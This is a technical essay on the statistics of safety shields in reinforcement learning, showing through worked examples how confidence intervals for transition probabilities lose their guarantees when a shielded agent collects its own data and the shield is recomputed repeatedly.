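# Confidence intervals for transition probabilities when a shielded agent collects its own data

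## Shields built from estimated transition probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error, using numerical rewards that rate the results of its actions. For each situation, a shield lists the actions that keep the risk of an accident tolerable and blocks all others, both during and after training. Making this list requires knowing how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and in most applications nobody knows these probabilities in advance. The usual solution is to estimate them from data, put a confidence interval around each estimate, and design the shield for the worst case that the intervals allow.

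The statistics behind this remedy are simple when the data come from a separate experiment, but harder to get right when the shielded agent collects the data itself, because the shield then influences which data the agent collects, and those data determine when the shield changes.

### The model and the shield

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a transition function P. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s,a,s′), regardless of what happened earlier. A state and an action available in it form a state-action pair, and each pair has its own distribution over successor states. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can be random and can depend on the history.

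*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which brought shields into reinforcement learning, defines a safety specification as one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. "The water tank never falls below one litre" is an example. With a little extra memory added to the state, every such specification reduces to avoiding a set of unsafe states. Zero risk is often impossible in a random environment, so the specification comes with a risk threshold θ, the largest probability of violation that the shield allows.

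Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shield before learning began, from an environment model that contained no probabilities. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) blocked an action when its violation probability was too large compared with that of the safest action in the same state. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) used an absolute threshold and proved that the agent respects it throughout training when the environment's safety-relevant probabilities are known exactly.

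Their construction rests on one number per state, β(s), the smallest violation probability that any policy can achieve from s. It satisfies

β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s,a,s′) β(s′), summed over the successors s′.

Value iteration solves this by starting with β = 0 on all safe states and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Stopping early makes β too small, so the shield may allow actions that are too risky. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use variants that also yield an upper bound. The simplest shield then allows action a in state s whenever Σ P(s,a,s′) β(s′) is at most θ. This rule has no memory, so an agent can run a risk of almost θ at one state and the same again at the next. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this by attaching to each state a remaining violation budget, which starts at θ and must not be exceeded on average.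 The difference hardly matters for the statistical question, and the memoryless rule is easier to follow.

### From counts to allowed actions

For example, a robot in front of a narrow ledge can take the action "cross". It slips and falls with unknown probability p, and otherwise reaches the far side. With θ = 0.10 and no other danger, a shield given the true value of p would allow crossing exactly when p is at most 0.10.

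When the transition probabilities are unknown, they have to be estimated from counts. The visit count N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and N(s,a,s′) is the number of those visits that led to s′. The empirical frequency is N(s,a,s′)/N(s,a). Treating it as the true probability, roughly as Jansen and colleagues did when they modelled the movements of other agents, is risky when samples are small. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a possibly biased die that is thrown five times without showing a particular face. The frequency of that face is 0, yet at an error probability of 0.1 the data are compatible with a true probability as high as 0.55.

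That figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality. One looks at a single successor and treats every visit to the pair as a coin toss, a success if the successor appears and a failure otherwise. For n independent tosses with success probability p and observed frequency p̂,

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an error probability δ and solving for ε gives the interval p̂ ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ). Quadrupling n halves the interval's width. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) contains the one-sided version of this derivation, with the visit count in place of n.

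Suppose the robot has tried the ledge 1,024 times and slipped 50 times, and that δ = 0.01 for this one probability. The frequency is 0.0488 and the half-width is 0.0509, so the upper end of the interval is 0.0997. That is below 0.10, so the shield allows crossing. With 51 slips in the same number of tries, the upper end would be 0.1007 and the shield would still block crossing.

Many implementations instead use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is computed from the binomial distribution itself rather than a bound on it. Its upper end is the largest slip probability under which 50 or fewer slips in 1,024 trials would have probability at least δ/2, and its lower end is the smallest under which 50 or more would. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) describes the result as typically tighter than Hoeffding's, and it is never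 wider. If u is the Clopper-Pearson upper end, the probability of so few slips under u is δ/2. Hoeffding's one-sided inequality bounds that probability by exp(−2n(u − p̂)²), so u − p̂ is at most the Hoeffding half-width. At the ledge, the Clopper-Pearson interval is much narrower, running from about 0.033 to about 0.069. The ledge example still uses Hoeffding's formula because its width depends only on n, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

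A real model has thousands of unknown probabilities, and the shield needs all their intervals to be correct at once. If there are m transitions and each gets an interval with error probability δ/m, then by the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most m · δ/m = δ. The coverage event, in which every interval in use contains its true probability, therefore has probability at least 1 − δ. The union bound doesn't require the intervals to be independent, and they aren't, because the frequencies at each state-action pair must sum to 1.

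Covering all transitions simultaneously widens the intervals only modestly. In a gridworld with 225 states and 5 actions, if nobody knows which successors are possible, all 225 × 225 × 5 = 253,125 conceivable transitions need an interval. Dividing an overall error probability of 0.05 equally among them gives each about 0.0000002. Because the half-width of a Hoeffding interval depends on the error probability δ only through the square root of a logarithm, the intervals are about 2.1 times as wide as they would be for a single transition.

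Replacing the unknown probabilities with intervals turns the model into an interval MDP, a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in intervals. Robust value iteration solves it with the same recursion as before, but uses the largest value of the sum Σ P(s,a,s′) β(s′) over all distributions that fit the intervals. This maximum is easy to compute by giving each successor the lower end of its interval, then assigning the remaining probability to the most dangerous successors first, up to their upper ends.

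A second action at the ledge, "climb down", leads to a fall (violation probability 1), to loose gravel (0.2) or to a path (0), with observed frequencies 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75. The frequencies alone give a risk of 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09, which is under the threshold. If each frequency has an interval of half-width 0.05, the lower ends are 0, 0.15 and 0.70, which leaves a probability of 0.15 to assign. The worst case assigns 0.10 of it to the fall, which reaches its upper end, and the remaining 0.05 to the gravel, which rises to 0.20. The worst-case risk is then 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14, which is over the threshold, so the shield blocks the action.

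### Why coverage makes the shield sound

When the coverage event occurs, the true transition function is one of the candidates over which robust value iteration maximises. A policy's worst-case violation probability is then at least as large as its true violation probability, so if the worst case is at most θ, the true probability is too. This step is deterministic, so the only statistical uncertainty is whether the coverage event has occurred.

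In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) assume that the learned intervals contain the true probabilities, prove that every policy the shield admits then meets the specification, and attach the confidence level afterwards. With a threshold of θ = 0.10, a correctly shielded robot may fall in one attempt out of ten. With an error probability of δ = 0.01, there is a probability of up to 0.01 that the intervals are wrong, in which case the theorem gives no limit on how often the robot falls.

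The argument also requires some knowledge of which successors are possible, because a successor that has never appeared in n visits may still have a small positive probability, and no amount of data can rule this out. One can assume known support, meaning that the possible successors of each state-action pair are known and only their probabilities are not. One can instead assume that every transition that exists has probability at least p_min. Then, once the lower confidence bounds for the observed successors add up to more than 1 − p_min, no unobserved successor can exist, up to the error probability already allowed.

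### A simulator first, or the agent's own experience

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish three kinds of access to the environment that can supply the counts. With the strongest, the experimenter can sample any state-action pair directly. With a weaker kind, the experimenter can only start at the initial state, choose actions along the way, and reset. The third provides only a fixed batch of old data.

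Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues have the strongest kind of data. They draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state-action pair from a simulator before computing any shield. From these samples they build Clopper-Pearson intervals at an overall confidence of 0.95, then compute the shield before they start training the agent. They compare four shields: one that uses the true probabilities, one that treats the empirical frequencies as true, and two built from intervals, one with known support and one with a known p_min. They test on two variants each of a media-streaming buffer, a gridworld with bombs, and a Pacman game. For Pacman they compute the shield on a reduced model of 4,624 states that leaves out the coins, since coins affect the reward but not safety.

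Both interval-based shields met the required safety level whenever they existed, and their rewards approached those of the fully informed shield as the samples grew. With few samples, they sometimes did not exist. In the slippery Pacman variant, the intervals were at first so wide that no policy could meet the threshold in the worst case. The shield built on frequencies often earned good rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently failed to meet the safety threshold.

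The measurements are thin evidence for safety, though. Each satisfaction rate comes from 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three random seeds. One gridworld variant has θ = 0.01, but a policy with a 3% violation rate would still complete all 45 episodes without a violation about a quarter of the time. The experiments do show convincingly that ignoring the uncertainty leads to failures. The claim that the robust shields stay below a small θ rests on the theorem, and therefore on the coverage event.

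In this set-up, the experimenters choose the number of samples, the draws from each state-action pair are independent, and data collection ends before the shield makes its first decision. The coverage guarantee is therefore valid, and a single coverage event is enough for all of training.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a simulator is often missing. Accidents during data collection are then real, so protection has to begin with the first episode. Their method fills the table of counts from the agent's own steps and periodically resynthesizes the shield, recomputing it from the updated intervals. A small share of exploratory steps bypasses the shield, so the agent still gathers some data on blocked actions. Of the estimators they test, only the familiar Hoeffding bound with δ split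 over all transitions has a finite-sample guarantee.

The formula is the same as in the simulator case, but n is now the visit count N(s,a), which is random. It depends on what earlier shields allowed, what the agent had learned to prefer, and how earlier transitions turned out. The time when the shield starts to allow an action is also random, and it depends on the same outcomes used to compute the interval.

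### For each count, or for every count at once

Write C(n) for the interval after n trials. Hoeffding's inequality provides the following guarantee:

For each n: Pr( p lies in C(n) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A shield that may consult its interval at any moment would need something else:

Pr( for every n, p lies in C(n) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The two guarantees differ only in whether "for every n" stands outside or inside the probability, as Kueffner and colleagues stress. An interval with the guarantee in the upper line is a fixed-sample interval. It holds at one sample count, and *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) states that someone must choose that count before seeing any data. A sequence of intervals that satisfies the lower line is a confidence sequence.

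A fixed-sample guarantee can hold at every sample count even when every run contains a wrong interval. In an artificial example, there are 100 equally likely runs and 100 sample counts, and the interval in run k misses the true value only at count k. Exactly one run in 100 has a wrong interval at each count, so the fixed-sample guarantee holds at all 100 counts with δ = 0.01. Someone who picks a count in advance will be misled 1 percent of the time, but a procedure that tends to stop when the interval is wrong could be misled every time. With real intervals, misses cluster because the data at 1,023 trials and at 1,024 are almost the same. The fixed-sample guarantee alone does not determine how much this clustering helps.

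The union bound over transitions covers thousands of intervals simultaneously, each at a single sample count, but it does not account for recomputing the same interval as the agent collects more samples.

In the ledge example, the robot slipped in 50 of 1,024 trials, and the upper end of the confidence interval is 0.0997. If an engineer had fixed the number of trials beforehand and run them in a simulator, the shield's decision to allow "cross" would rest on a method that errs at most once in a hundred uses. Now suppose the agent gathered the same data itself, with the shield resynthesized after every attempt and set to allow "cross" once the upper end fell to 0.10. The counts and the formula are the same, but does the interval still justify allowing "cross"?

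## What changes when past outcomes decide which actions are sampled

A robot that decides for itself when to cross the ledge has the same probability of slipping on each attempt as a robot in a simulator. Its earlier outcomes affect only how often it crosses. The individual outcomes are therefore as good as those from a simulator, and the only difficulty is that the sample size is random.

### One tape for each state-action pair

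Suppose that every state-action pair has a tape, written before the run begins. The tape for (s,a) is an endless list of successor states drawn independently from P(s,a), and the tapes are independent of one another. At each step, the agent observes its state s and picks an action a based on everything that has happened so far. It then reads the next unread entry on the tape for (s,a) and moves to that state. If the policy is random, its random choices come from a separate source.

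A run produced in this way has the same distribution as a run in the real environment. The agent's choices up to a given step depend on entries it has already read, so the next entry is independent of the history and equals s′ with probability P(s,a,s′). By the Markov property, a real transition to s′ has the same probability. The probability of any finite run is therefore the same product in both cases, with one factor for each choice of action and one for each successor.

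This means that one can calculate probabilities about the agent's record as if the tapes existed. The first n entries of a tape are n independent draws, and they are there even if the agent never reads that far. Hoeffding's inequality applies to them without any change. If N is the number of visits the agent eventually makes to the pair, and C(n) is the interval after n visits, then for each fixed n

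Pr( N ≥ n and C(n) misses p ) ≤ Pr( the interval from the first n entries misses p ) ≤ δ.

If an engineer decides in advance to compute the ledge interval once, at the 1,024th crossing, it doesn't matter why the agent made those crossings when it did. The probability that the agent reaches 1,024 crossings and the interval is wrong is at most 0.01, the same bound as in the simulator.

The argument is closely related to a theorem about gambling systems that Joseph Doob proved in the 1930s. A gambler watches an endless series of independent outcomes with a common distribution. Before each one, she decides from the earlier outcomes alone whether to bet on it or skip it. If she bets infinitely often, the outcomes she bets on are also independent, with the same distribution. Probabilists call this optional skipping. An agent skips a state-action pair whenever it does something else, but it may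 also abandon the pair forever, which the theorem excludes. The tape covers this case because its unread part supplies the outcomes of visits that never took place.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, needed such an argument because their agent prefers actions whose intervals still allow a high reward, which makes its visits depend heavily on past outcomes. In an appendix, they prove that, for any state-action pair and any list of m outcomes, the probability that the agent visits the pair at least m times and sees exactly that list on the first m visits is at most the probability that m independent draws produce it.

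In their proof, the probability that the visits take place and their outcomes match the list is a product with one factor for each visit. The factor for visit i is the probability, given that the earlier outcomes matched, that the visit takes place and produces the ith outcome on the list. This factor is the probability that the visit takes place times the probability of the outcome given that it does. By the Markov property, the second probability doesn't depend on the earlier outcomes. The first is at most 1, so replacing it by 1 for every visit bounds the product by the one for independent draws. Summing over all lists for which the interval misses gives the inequality for C(n) above.

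Under this result, a sampling strategy can direct the agent anywhere without changing the distribution on any tape. This applies to the sampling heuristics in Wienhöft's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Model Checking with Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which are inspired by how people learn. In the algorithms of Kueffner and colleagues, the choice of action may also depend on earlier samples, while successive estimates for a pair use a single stream of samples from one distribution.

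### The number of entries read depends on the entries

Strehl and Littman illustrate the difficulty with an environment that has three states and one action. State 1 always leads to state 2. State 2 leads back to state 1 or on to state 3, each with probability 1/2, and the agent can never leave state 3. To visit state 2 for the mth time, the agent must have returned to state 1 after each of the m − 1 earlier visits. Once the agent leaves state 2 for the mth time, the observed frequency of returning is therefore either 1 or (m − 1)/m, although the true probability is 1/2.

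With δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding interval after twelve visits has a half-width of 0.39. Its lower end is at least 0.52, so the interval is wrong in every run that reaches twelve visits. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because only one run in 2,048 gets that far. The inequality limits the probability that a run both reaches twelve visits and has a wrong interval, but not how often the interval is wrong among the runs that reach twelve visits.

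Strehl and Littman conclude that any upper bound for independent samples also holds for samples that the agent collects. This is correct when the number of visits is fixed beforehand. Their analysis accounts for this condition by having the agent ignore everything it observes at a state-action pair after the mth visit, and by dividing the error probability for each interval by m.

The same environment shows what happens at a random count. Going from state 2 to state 1 and back amounts to repeating an action, and reaching state 3 amounts to ending the episode. So take an action that repeats with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the episode, and calculate the repeat frequency when the episode is over. If the agent has taken the action N times, it has seen N − 1 repeats and one end, and the frequency is (N − 1)/N. Half of all episodes end at the first try and give a frequency of 0. A quarter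 give 1/2, an eighth give 2/3, and so on. Since N = n has probability (1/2)ⁿ, the mean frequency is

1 − Σ (1/n)(1/2)ⁿ = 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.307, summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

The true value is 0.5. The frequency is too low on average because reading stops exactly when the agent reaches an "end" entry. This happens even though nothing in the example learns or reacts to data and there is no choice of action. Long strings of repeats pull the frequency up, but each episode contributes only one frequency to the average, however many tries it contains.

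The totals behave better than the ratio. An episode has 2 tries and 1 repeat on average, and 1/2 is the correct probability. In general, every visit adds p successes on average given the record so far, so the expected number of successes is p times the expected number of visits, provided that the latter is finite. As the number of successes is N times the frequency p̂, it follows that E[N(p̂ − p)] = 0. If the agent always makes at least one visit, rearranging gives

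E[p̂] − p = −Cov(N, p̂) / E[N].

When high frequencies tend to occur with many visits, the covariance is positive and the frequency is too low on average. For the repeating action, the covariance is 2 ln 2 − 1 ≈ 0.386 and the mean count is 2, so the formula gives −0.193, which equals 0.307 − 0.5.

The interval's guarantee has a similar problem. Splitting the error according to the value of the count gives

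Pr( C(N) misses p ) = Σ Pr( N = n and C(n) misses p ), summed over n.

If the count is independent of the entries on the tape, each term is Pr(N = n) times a probability of at most δ, so the sum is at most δ. If the count depends on the entries, we only know that each term is at most δ, and a sum of many such terms can be much larger. Putting N(s,a) into Hoeffding's formula still gives an interval, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer guarantees that the interval covers the true probability with probability at least 1 − δ.

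### Biased frequencies and wrong intervals

Most of what statisticians know about the direction of the bias comes from bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown mean rewards in a single state. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) showed that, for a broad class of strategies that favour actions with good results, the average observed reward of an action is lower in expectation than its true mean.

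Suppose two actions each succeed with probability 1/2. The agent tries both once, then gives a third try to whichever did better, tossing a coin if they are level. If the first action fails and the second succeeds, the first action's observed success frequency stays at 0. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the first gets another try, which on average lowers its frequency from 1 to 0.75. Its expected frequency is 0.875 when both succeed and 0.125 when both fail. The average over these four equally likely cases is 0.4375 instead of 0.5, because the agent is more likely to retry an action after a success than after a failure, so low frequencies tend to go uncorrected.

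The bias can also be upward. In *Are Sample Means in Multi-Armed Bandits Positively or Negatively Biased?* (2019), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo separated the effect of sampling from two others that push an action's average up: stopping the experiment when the action looks good, and reporting only the action that looks best. In the example with two actions, an agent that tried each action only once and reported the better result would report 0.75 on average.

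A confidence interval can still contain the true probability when the observed frequency is biased. For the repeating action with δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding interval at the end of the episode misses 1/2 only if the agent made twelve or more tries. This happens with probability 0.0005, a hundredth of δ, even though the frequency is on average almost 0.2 too low. Short episodes cause most of the bias, but their intervals are very wide.

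A confidence interval can miss the true probability too often even when the observed frequency is unbiased. Suppose a transition has probability 1/2, like a fair coin toss, and we compute a Clopper-Pearson interval at δ = 0.05. After six tosses, the interval misses 1/2 only if all six land the same way, which has probability 0.031. After nine, it misses only if at least eight land the same way, which has probability 0.039. If the agent instead stops after six tosses when all six land the same way, and otherwise continues to nine, the mean frequency is still exactly 1/2 because the rule treats heads and tails alike. But the interval now misses with probability 0.055, above the guaranteed limit of 0.05, because every run that would have missed at six still misses and some others miss at nine.

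A shield needs intervals with valid coverage, and correcting the bias of an estimated frequency doesn't guarantee that the interval around it contains the true probability as often as it should. An agent that stops sampling because of what its interval shows can reduce coverage far more than this rule with two possible counts.

### Data sets with a fixed number of episodes

Counts are also random when the data are old and nothing is recomputed. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build an interval MDP from a data set collected by an existing policy. They then compute a shield and search for a policy that improves on the old one while respecting the shield. They assume the support is known and divide an overall error probability of 0.1 over the transitions.

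For each transition, they compute the Hoeffding half-width from the number of visits to the state-action pair in the data set, "since we know the sample sizes". These sizes are known only once the data have been collected. In three of the four benchmarks (randomly generated MDPs, the Frozen Lake gridworld and a simplified Pacman), the experimenters fix the number of episodes. In the fourth, a boat on a river above a waterfall, they fix the total number of transitions. In all four, the number of visits to a given pair is random and can depend on the outcomes of earlier visits to that pair. On Frozen Lake, for example, falling into a hole ends the episode, so the pair can't be visited again in that episode.

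The paper states its safety theorem as conditional on the data set, but once the data are fixed, the intervals are fixed too, and they either contain the true probabilities or don't. In Hoeffding's inequality, a probability of 0.9 is taken over the data sets that the old policy might have produced, and the visit counts differ between them. Conditioning on the counts alone doesn't solve the problem, because the counts can determine the outcomes. For example, if a single episode of the repeating action contains twelve tries, the outcomes must have been eleven repeats and one end.

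Meggendorfer and colleagues also assume a given sequence of samples for each pair and describe their estimation methods as agnostic of the sampling method. The formulas work with samples from any source, but their guarantee is for a fixed number of samples and doesn't account for how that number was determined.

Fixing the number of episodes may do little harm in practice. With 10 episodes of the repeating action, the mean repeat frequency is already 0.475, and with 100 it is 0.4975. The Clopper-Pearson interval provably remains valid for this action at any fixed number K of episodes and any repeat probability. Suppose the Kth end occurs on try n. The interval for the probability of ending lies entirely above the true value only if the probability of K or more ends in n tries is below δ/2. This condition holds for every n up to some n*, so the interval is too high only if the Kth end arrives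 by try n*. That happens exactly when the first n* tries contain at least K ends, which has probability below δ/2. A similar argument covers intervals that lie too low. The Hoeffding interval is wider, so it is valid too.

This proof depends on the simple link between the outcomes and the count. In a larger environment, the count at a pair can depend on several of its outcomes and on what happens at other pairs, and the proof of the paper's general theorem doesn't address this. The policy that collects the data is fixed in advance, so outcomes influence the counts only through the environment. If the agent learned while collecting data, outcomes would also influence the counts by changing its policy.

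A different problem concerns the centre of the interval. Galesloot and colleagues don't use the empirical frequency but the mode of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of combining counts with prior assumptions. With m possible successors, a prior parameter α for each, and k visits out of N that led to the successor in question, their estimate is

(k + α − 1) / (N + m(α − 1)).

This is equivalent to adding α − 1 invented observations of each successor to the data. The benchmarks use values of α between 2 and 10. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the likely distance between the true probability and the empirical frequency, so it doesn't justify using the same half-width around a different centre.

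At the ledge, the shift makes the shield block crossing. With α = 5, the 50 slips in 1,024 crossings become 54 in 1,032, which raises the upper end of the interval from 0.0997 to 0.1032. More generally, the prior pulls every estimate towards 1/m, raising the estimates of rare accidents and lowering those of common outcomes.

The interval can then be certain to miss the true probability. Suppose a state-action pair has nine possible successors, one of which has probability 0.99, and that α = 10. After 81 visits, the estimate for this successor can be at most 90/162, or 0.56. If a total error probability of 0.1 is divided equally among a million transitions, each gets one in ten million, and the half-width is 0.32. The upper end is therefore at most 0.88, so the interval misses 0.99 whatever the data were. With enough visits, the shift in the estimate becomes negligible relative to the half-width,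 because the shift shrinks like 1/N and the half-width like 1/√N. Centring the interval on the empirical frequency avoids the problem altogether.

The experiments would not have revealed either weakness, because Galesloot and colleagues don't report how often the intervals contained the true probabilities. They measure the reward of the resulting policies and judge safety by whether it is negative. They repeat each experiment 1,000 times, with a new data set each time, and find clear gains from shielding when data are scarce. In Pacman, the average of the worst ten shielded runs is better than the average of all unshielded runs at every data set size.

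### A blocked action stops producing data

An agent that prefers rewarding actions can still return to one it has neglected, unless a shield blocks that action. After that, the action's count stops growing, its interval stops shrinking, and its observed frequency stays wherever it happened to be.

Suppose the true slip probability at the ledge is 0.05, below the threshold of 0.10. The shield has just allowed crossing after 50 slips in 1,024 attempts, and it recomputes the interval after each new attempt. If the robot slips on the next attempt, the record becomes 51 slips in 1,025, the upper end of the interval rises to 0.1006, and the shield blocks crossing again. The robot must make nine attempts without a slip before another slip would no longer trigger a block. The probability of at least one slip in nine attempts is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 percent. That is the chance that the shield blocks a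 safe enough action again within nine attempts, and under a strict shield the block is permanent.

Exploratory steps that bypass the shield, as in the method of Brorholt and colleagues, can end a block, but this may take a long time. If the robot slips on the next attempt, it needs nine safe crossings to reopen the ledge. If it bypasses the shield and crosses on one in every hundred visits, that takes about 900 visits on average, even if it doesn't slip again. These crossings also expose the robot to the danger the shield is meant to prevent.

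The opposite error, where the shield mistakenly permits an action, tends to correct itself. If the true slip probability were 0.12, each crossing would add 0.12 slips on average, while the number of slips allowed before the shield blocks the action grows by less than 0.10 per crossing. The shield will therefore eventually block the action if the agent keeps crossing. But this correction requires actual slips, and if the agent stops crossing the ledge before then, the mistaken permission stays in place too.

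The bias formula shows the same pattern. After a record with many slips, the shield blocks the action and visits become fewer, so the covariance between slip frequency and visit count is negative. The slip frequency is therefore too high on average, which makes the shield more cautious than necessary. This reduces reward but doesn't undermine the claim that allowed actions are safe. That claim would fail if the interval were too low when the shield allowed the action, which can happen even if the slip frequency is too high on average.

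### When no tape exists

The tape argument assumes that each pair has a single distribution over successors, the same at every visit. This holds only if the state records everything that affects the outcome. Suppose that the robot slips with probability 0.02 when the ledge is dry and 0.20 when it is wet, but the shield's model has just one state called "at the ledge". If a share w of the crossings takes place on wet rock, the slip frequency tends to

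0.02(1 − w) + 0.20w = 0.02 + 0.18w.

The value depends on when the robot crosses, which depends on its policy. If one crossing in ten is on wet rock, the frequency tends to 0.038 and the shield allows crossing. Then the agent learns that deliveries in the rain earn more, so nine crossings in ten are on wet rock. Its average slip probability per crossing is now 0.182, almost twice the threshold, although the ledge hasn't changed.

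The proof by Strehl and Littman breaks down at the step that uses the Markov property. When the robot is at the ledge again, the probability of a slip may still depend on the past, because earlier observations and choices carry information about the weather. The next outcome at the ledge therefore can't be drawn in advance without knowing when it will be used.

More data of the same kind don't help. After 100,000 crossings, mostly on dry rock, the Hoeffding interval at δ = 0.01 runs from about 0.033 to 0.043. If the weather is independent from one crossing to the next, this interval is valid for the average slip probability under the old policy, but it excludes both slip probabilities the robot actually faces. The shield needs a bound that also holds under the policies the agent might learn later.

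This situation can easily arise by accident. Designers compute shields on reduced models because full models are too large, while the agent often chooses its actions using all its sensor data. An agent that can see the rain can respond to a difference that the shield's model leaves out. Leaving out information is harmless if that information doesn't affect the transition probabilities that matter for safety. For example, two Pacman positions that differ only in their coins can share a tape.

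At the ledge, the designer can add the weather to the state. Dry and wet crossings then have separate tapes, and the argument is valid again. If the shield can't observe the weather, its interval has to include the slip probability for every condition the robot might meet, up to 0.20. The shield then blocks crossing, however low the combined slip frequency is.

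## Why recomputing until the interval looks good breaks the guarantee

A shield that learns during operation normally allows a blocked action as soon as the action's worst-case risk falls to the threshold. That moment is a stopping time, a random time that an observer can recognise from the record so far. By the tape argument, every attempt still yields an ordinary independent draw. But the shield acts on its interval exactly when the draws so far have been favourable, and the fixed-sample guarantee doesn't cover an interval selected in this way.

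### Unblocking an action at the first opportunity

In the ledge example with θ = 0.10, the shield uses a Clopper-Pearson interval with δ = 0.10, so each end errs with probability at most 0.05. The shield blocks crossing at first, so the data come from exploratory steps that bypass it. The upper end is below 0.10 exactly when a slip probability of 0.10 would give the observed number of slips or fewer with probability less than 0.05. With no slips, this takes 29 attempts, because 0.9²⁸ = 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ = 0.047. One slip raises the requirement to 46 attempts, two to 61, three to 76 and four to 89.

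Suppose the true slip probability is slightly above 0.10, so the ledge is just too dangerous to cross. The shield recomputes the interval after every attempt and unblocks crossing the first time the interval's upper end is low enough.

| Attempts | Slips allowed | Probability of passing this check alone | Probability of having unblocked by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 46 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.072 |
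| 61 | 2 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| 76 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.103 |
| 89 | 4 | 0.050 | 0.115 |

The second row adds the runs with exactly one slip in 46 attempts, provided that the slip came in the first 29. Otherwise the shield would already have unblocked the ledge. These runs have probability 29 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ = 0.025. The later rows are computed the same way. Each check errs at most 5 percent of the time, as the interval guarantees, but after 89 attempts the shield has wrongly unblocked the ledge in 11.5 percent of runs, and the figure keeps rising. The figure is lower for more dangerous ledges. After 89 attempts it is 5.0 percent with a slip probability of 0.12 and 1.4 percent with 0.15.

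Even though the procedure stops only once, the interval it stops with need not have error probability δ, because Pr( C(n) misses p, given that we stopped at n ) can differ from Pr( C(n) misses p ). At the ledge, the shield unblocks crossing at attempt 29 only if the upper end is below 0.10. The true value is above 0.10, so the interval is wrong in every run that stops there, and the conditional probability of an error is 1. The unconditional probability is only about 0.07, which is the sum of 0.047 for runs without a slip and 0.022 for runs with seven or more slips, where the lower end lies above the true value. With a true slip probability of 0.05, the interval is right at every stopping point in the table.

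Therefore, no choice of δ can guarantee, for every slip probability, that an interval is probably correct given that the shield has acted on it. A designer can instead hope to limit the probability that the shield ever unblocks an action that is too dangerous.

The same problem arises if a designer ends exploration once the shield is permissive enough, for example when it allows some route to the goal. If the shield then keeps its last intervals permanently, later slips can no longer correct a record that contained too few slips by chance. Dividing δ among the state-action pairs accounts for choosing among many routes, but not for choosing when to stop.

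A designer may also have the shield recompute only after a surprising outcome. Recomputing after every slip favours blocking, because the slip frequency has just jumped. Recomputing after a long stretch without a slip favours permission. A single calculation at, say, the tenth slip would be valid with a Clopper-Pearson interval, by the same proof as for a fixed number of episodes, but recomputing at every slip repeats the test.

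### Error rates under repeated checks

Medical statisticians faced this problem decades ago, in trials where doctors analysed the results as patients came in. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often a test rejects a true hypothesis at least once if someone repeats it after each observation. Their figures apply directly to intervals, since a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval excludes 1/2 exactly when the matching test at the 5 percent level rejects 1/2. Ludbrook reproduces some of them in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003):

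| Observations, with a test after each | Fair coin | Normally distributed data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.194 |
| 20 | 0.107 | 0.248 |
| 50 | 0.171 | 0.320 |
| 100 | 0.227 | 0.374 |

The entry for ten coin tosses is the earlier example, in which someone stops after six identical tosses or continues to nine. Repeated checking does less harm at first with the coin because no result from fewer than six tosses can exclude 1/2, whereas an interval from normal data can exclude the true mean from the first observation.

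The simulation in *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014), with 10,000 runs per entry, also gives an error rate of 0.227 for 100 tosses. At the nominal error probability of 0.01 used in the original ledge example, the simulated error rate is 0.056 after 100 tosses and 0.066 after 150. For normal data at the 5 percent level, the online chapter *Sequential Analysis* cites error rates of 0.142 after five equally spaced looks and 0.530 after a thousand.

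Successive intervals share most of their data, so a hundred checks are far less likely to produce an error than a hundred independent tests, which would almost certainly produce at least one. The added risk depends on how much the data set grows between checks. In both columns, going from 50 observations to 100 raises the error rate by a little over five percentage points. Going from 100 to 1,000, which is more than three doublings, raises the rate for normal data by another 16 points. The rate rises more slowly as data accumulate, but it approaches 1 if the checks continue indefinitely.

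### The law of the iterated logarithm

The reason is a theorem about how far a frequency strays from the true probability in the long run. Let S(n) be the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability p, strictly between 0 and 1. The law of the iterated logarithm states that, with probability 1,

lim sup |S(n) − np| / √( 2p(1 − p) n ln ln n ) = 1, as n → ∞.

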